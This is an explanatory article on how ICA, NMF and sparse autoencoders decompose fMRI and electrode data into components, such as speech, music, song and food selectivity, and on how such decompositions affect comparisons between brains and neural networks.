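Independent component analysis (ICA), as auditory researchers use it, assumes that the components' weights vary independently across voxels and don't follow a bell curve. Adding independent quantities usually gives a distribution closer to a bell curve, so ICA finds the components whose weights are furthest from one. Suppose 10% of voxels contain speech cells and, independently, 10% contain music cells. Each true component then has zero weight in 90% of voxels, but "speech + music" has zero weight in only 81%. *Distinct higher-order representations of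 natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* describes the search as minimising entropy, because a bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. If the true weights did follow bell curves, ICA could not distinguish the true components from mixtures such as "speech + music".

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead assumes that R and W contain no negative numbers. This rules out "speech − music", which would respond negatively to music, and NMF doesn't require the components to be independent. But several solutions may still fit the data. If each population supplies at least 20% of the signal in every voxel, the components 0.8 × speech + 0.2 × music and 0.2 × speech + 0.8 × music also reproduce every voxel without negative weights. A Bayesian version of NMF adds a preference for small values, which works like the L1 penalty in an SAE.

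SAEs rely on each component being active for only a few inputs, whereas this form of ICA relies on how the weights vary across voxels. An SAE is therefore better suited to a population that is rarely active but spread evenly over a region, and ICA to one that is often active but confined to a few voxels. SAEs can also learn more components than there are voxels.

### Speech and music in the auditory cortex

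In *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* (2015), Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott scanned ten people listening to 165 everyday sounds, such as a flushing toilet, a barking dog and a pop song. They analysed the responses of 11,065 voxels with a variant of ICA that used no information about what the sounds were or where the voxels lay. Six components explained more than 80% of the variance that repeated across scans, and adding more worsened predictions of held-out data.

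| Component | Strongest responses | Location of the largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low frequencies | low-frequency part of the primary auditory cortex |
| 2 | high frequencies | high-frequency part of the primary auditory cortex |
| 3 | rapid changes over time | near the front border of the primary auditory cortex |
| 4 | sounds with pitch | near its back border |
| 5 | speech | to the side of the primary auditory cortex |
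| 6 | music | in front of it and behind it |

The speech component responded at least as strongly to foreign languages as to English, although all the listeners were native English speakers, so its response doesn't depend on understanding the words. Of the 30 sounds that most excited the music component, listeners had classed 28 as music. The other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

The 80% figure is no evidence that these are the right six components, because any rotation of them would explain exactly as much. Better evidence comes from the first two components, which match a map of frequencies that earlier studies found in the primary auditory cortex. The weights also formed similar maps in different people, and a second algorithm gave very similar components. The agreement between the algorithms is less impressive because both looked for weights that don't follow a bell curve. It is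 more convincing that one component matches speech and another matches music, since the algorithm wasn't given these categories and an arbitrary rotation would be unlikely to separate them.

Music selectivity was weak in the raw voxels. To see how this can happen, suppose that a music population supplies 30% of a voxel's response to a melody and a pitch population supplies the rest. The voxel would respond 70% as strongly to a spoken sentence, which also has pitch, so it would barely seem to prefer music. According to the McDermott Lab, neither earlier studies nor the lab's own unpublished work had found clear evidence of music selectivity.

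### Testing the components with electrodes

Finer measurements can test whether components inferred from voxels correspond to more local neural activity. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes in their skulls for medical reasons. Responses were reliable at 272 electrodes. The researchers decomposed them into components with non-negative, sparse and smooth responses, rather than using ICA, and found ten reliable components.

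Two of the ten components responded almost only to speech, at different moments within each utterance. Another responded strongly to both sung and instrumental music, but also moderately to speech. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suspect that the algorithm had not fully separated music from speech, perhaps because few electrodes covered the area where music selectivity is strongest. They therefore used the category labels to fit a weighted sum of electrodes that would respond only to music. On sounds left out of the fitting, it responded to music and not to speech. The music response could therefore be separated from speech in these recordings, although the algorithm, which did not use labels, had not done so cleanly.

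The electrodes also revealed a component that the scans had missed, which responded almost only to music with singing. Its response to singing was significantly larger than its responses to speech and instrumental music added together, so it isn't a sum of speech and music selectivity. It also hardly responded to synthetic sounds that matched sung music in frequency and in how the sound changed over time.

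To link the two datasets, they used the electrode components to predict the speech and music components from the 2015 scans. The predictions accounted for more than 95% of the explainable variance. Because each prediction could combine all the electrode components, this result shows only that the electrode components contain the information in the two scan components. A rotated version of either scan component would have passed the same test.

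Individual electrodes provide better evidence because interpreting them doesn't require choosing a rotation. The team selected electrodes using part of the data and tested them on the rest, finding 173 that were selective for speech, 11 for music and 7 for song. The song electrodes were less selective than the song component, so the decomposition seems to have removed some mixing even at this finer scale. The algorithm still found nearly the same component when the team left out the seven song electrodes.

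The unlabelled method needed enough data to find a song component. It no longer found one when the team excluded all three patients with song-selective electrodes, which removed 122 of the 272 electrodes, but the method with labels still did.

The electrode recordings support the separation of speech from music, but the 2015 music component probably combined several neural populations. The six scan components could not reproduce the song response, although the original voxels contained a weak trace of it. Neither study changed brain activity, so they don't show whether the brain uses these components to recognise speech or music.

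This coarseness matters because researchers now use the six components as targets. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) tested how well audio networks predict each one. Recent networks trained on varied audio did best on the speech and music components. Pepino and colleagues note that the six components leave out about 20% of the variance, and that pooling voxels from all participants prevents comparisons between individuals.

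### Food and the visual pathways

In 2022 Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher applied voxel decomposition to the visual cortex and reported a component highly selective for food. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, extended this approach to three visual pathways. They used scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which each participant viewed about 10,000 photographs. They ran Bayesian NMF with 20 components 50 times for each pathway in each of four participants, combined each set of runs, and then kept the components most consistent across participants.

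The ventral pathway, which researchers associate with recognising objects, had components for faces, places, bodies, text and food. The lateral pathway had components for social interactions, implied motion and hand actions, among others. Components in the dorsal pathway, which helps guide actions, were harder to interpret, though some seemed to respond to scenes and implied motion.

Food was on the list only for the ventral pathway. The other pathways may still carry information about food, because the list would leave out components that were weak or varied between people. Marvi and colleagues chose 20 components, based on the 2022 study's estimate for the ventral pathway, and report similar results with 10 to 30.

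### Counting the concepts that components explain

Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, compared several decomposition methods on the same dataset. They wanted to know how many visual concepts each method could match to a pattern of voxels. The procedure works as follows:

1. Each method learns patterns of voxels separately in each of 19 visual regions.
2. AI models draw up a list of about 1,300 hypotheses, such as "open mouth" or "stone building", and label which of them apply to each image.
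3. For each pattern, the procedure selects the 0.2% of images that activate it most.
4. A hypothesis scores the share of those images that it applies to, multiplied by up to 2 if the concept is rare.
5. A hypothesis counts as explained if its best pattern scores above 0.5 on images that played no part in choosing that pattern.

Because of the multiplier in step 4, a rare concept can count as explained when it applies to little more than a quarter of the selected images. These are the percentages of hypotheses explained in four regions:

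| Region | Voxels | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA (bodies and actions) | 5.8% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| PPA (places) | 2.1% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| FFA (faces) | 2.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| VWFA (written words) | 3.0% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

The paper labels these ICA and SAE results "single", meaning that they use all the patterns from one trained decomposition, rather than one component or patterns pooled from several training runs or settings. The voxel figure likewise counts a hypothesis as explained if any one voxel in the region passes. In EBA, then, the best learned patterns matched two to three times as many concepts as the best individual voxels.

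The word-form area, VWFA, is the only region where ICA did worse than voxels, explaining only about three hypotheses. Wasserman and colleagues don't explain why, but the result may reflect how that ICA decomposition was trained rather than how the brain represents words. Pooled SAE and ICA patterns explained 11.8% of hypotheses there, while the two single decompositions could have explained at most 7.8% between them (7.6% for SAE and 0.2% for ICA). The rest must come from other training runs or settings.

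The advantage of ICA also depends heavily on artificial data. Each participant saw only about 10,000 images, so Wasserman and colleagues used a network that predicts fMRI responses from images to add responses to 120,000 more. The averages for all eight participants, over the whole visual cortex, were:

| Data | Voxels | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured responses only | 3.2% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
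| Measured and predicted responses | 6.5% | 15.6% | 16.5% |

With measured responses alone, SAEs still did better than voxels, but ICA did worse. Predicted responses lack the noise of real scans, which may help ICA, but they may also contain patterns from the prediction network instead of the brain.

When ICA learned its patterns from both measured and predicted responses but the procedure scored them on measured responses only, ICA still explained the most hypotheses, at 10.4%, compared with 5.6% for the SAE and 3.8% for voxels. The main results use a weaker test that averages the scores from measured and predicted responses, so a pattern that scored only 0.3 on real scans could still pass if it scored 0.8 on predicted ones.

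Sparsity accounts for only part of the SAEs' success. On the scores used to choose settings, the largest SAE explained 25.0% of hypotheses with the strongest sparsity penalty and 18.2% with no penalty. The comparison doesn't include random patterns, even though SAEs with random directions can score surprisingly well on language models.

The results also carry over between people better in some regions than in others. In EBA, pairs of participants shared an average of 84% of their explained concepts, and all eight shared an average of 61%, more than when the researchers shuffled the regions. In VWFA the figures were 73% and 41%, not significantly more than after shuffling. Wasserman and colleagues write that confirming the new patterns will require targeted experiments.

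### Comparing systems with different mixtures

Mixed responses also complicate comparisons between a network and a brain, or between two networks. Suppose one layer has a pure cat unit and a pure car unit, while another has the two mixed units from the earlier example (0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car and 0.6 × cat − 0.8 × car). The layers contain the same information, but if cat and car are independent and have equal variance, the best one-to-one pairing of their units has an average correlation of only 0.6.

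Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that such scores fall further as units mix more features. If each unit in one system responds to a single feature and each unit in the other mixes n features equally, the correlation between matching units is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

They tested this with pairs of toy networks that stored up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting values but arranged their shared features differently. Replacing the units with SAE latents raised the one-to-one score for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common. In pairs of image networks, latents raised the score in both layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50,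 a convolutional network, but lowered it in an earlier ResNet50 layer.

These increases are not specific evidence of superposition, because the cat and car layers differ only by a rotation and a flip. A better test is linear regression, which predicts each unit from a weighted sum of the other system's units. It would give a perfect score for those two layers, but it can fail when features share dimensions.

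For example, suppose one system has a unit that computes f1 − f2 and the other has a unit that computes f1 + f2, where the features are independent and each equals 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. The two units are uncorrelated, so linear regression from one to the other explains none of the variance. If an SAE first splits f1 − f2 into one latent per feature, the sum of the latents predicts f1 + f2 with an R² of about 0.89.

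Longon and colleagues found that one network's latents generally predicted another network's units better than the first network's units did. Using latents for both networks usually made the predictions worse, which they attribute to the combined errors of two SAEs. They then predicted voxel responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. For the participant they report in most detail, using latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and the other three participants showed similar patterns. They acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new, useful predictors instead of separating features that the networks already had.

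The improvement may not extend to language. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, predicted how eight people's brains responded to 200 sentences. Latents from Gemma 2 2B did about as well as the model's own responses. Their advantage was that predicting a voxel took only 18 latents on average, few enough for a person to inspect. But a latent that predicts a voxel may have a trivial meaning. Two of the latents that were often useful mainly tracked the number of tokens in a sentence.

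Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should ignore rotations. Longon and colleagues treat the lower scores as a distortion that hides shared features. Marvi and colleagues want a score that falls when the axes differ, and they developed one based on NMF. For each pair of images, it measures how often both images most strongly activate the same component, and compares the results between systems. Methods that ignore rotations gave image networks high similarity scores with all three visual pathways, whereas the new score was much higher for the ventral pathway than for the other two.

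Their argument for counting rotations is biological. Each neuron connects to only a small part of the previous brain region, so it may be able to read a feature carried by a few cells but not the same feature spread over thousands. A rotation would make no difference to later regions if they could read any weighted sum of earlier cells' responses.
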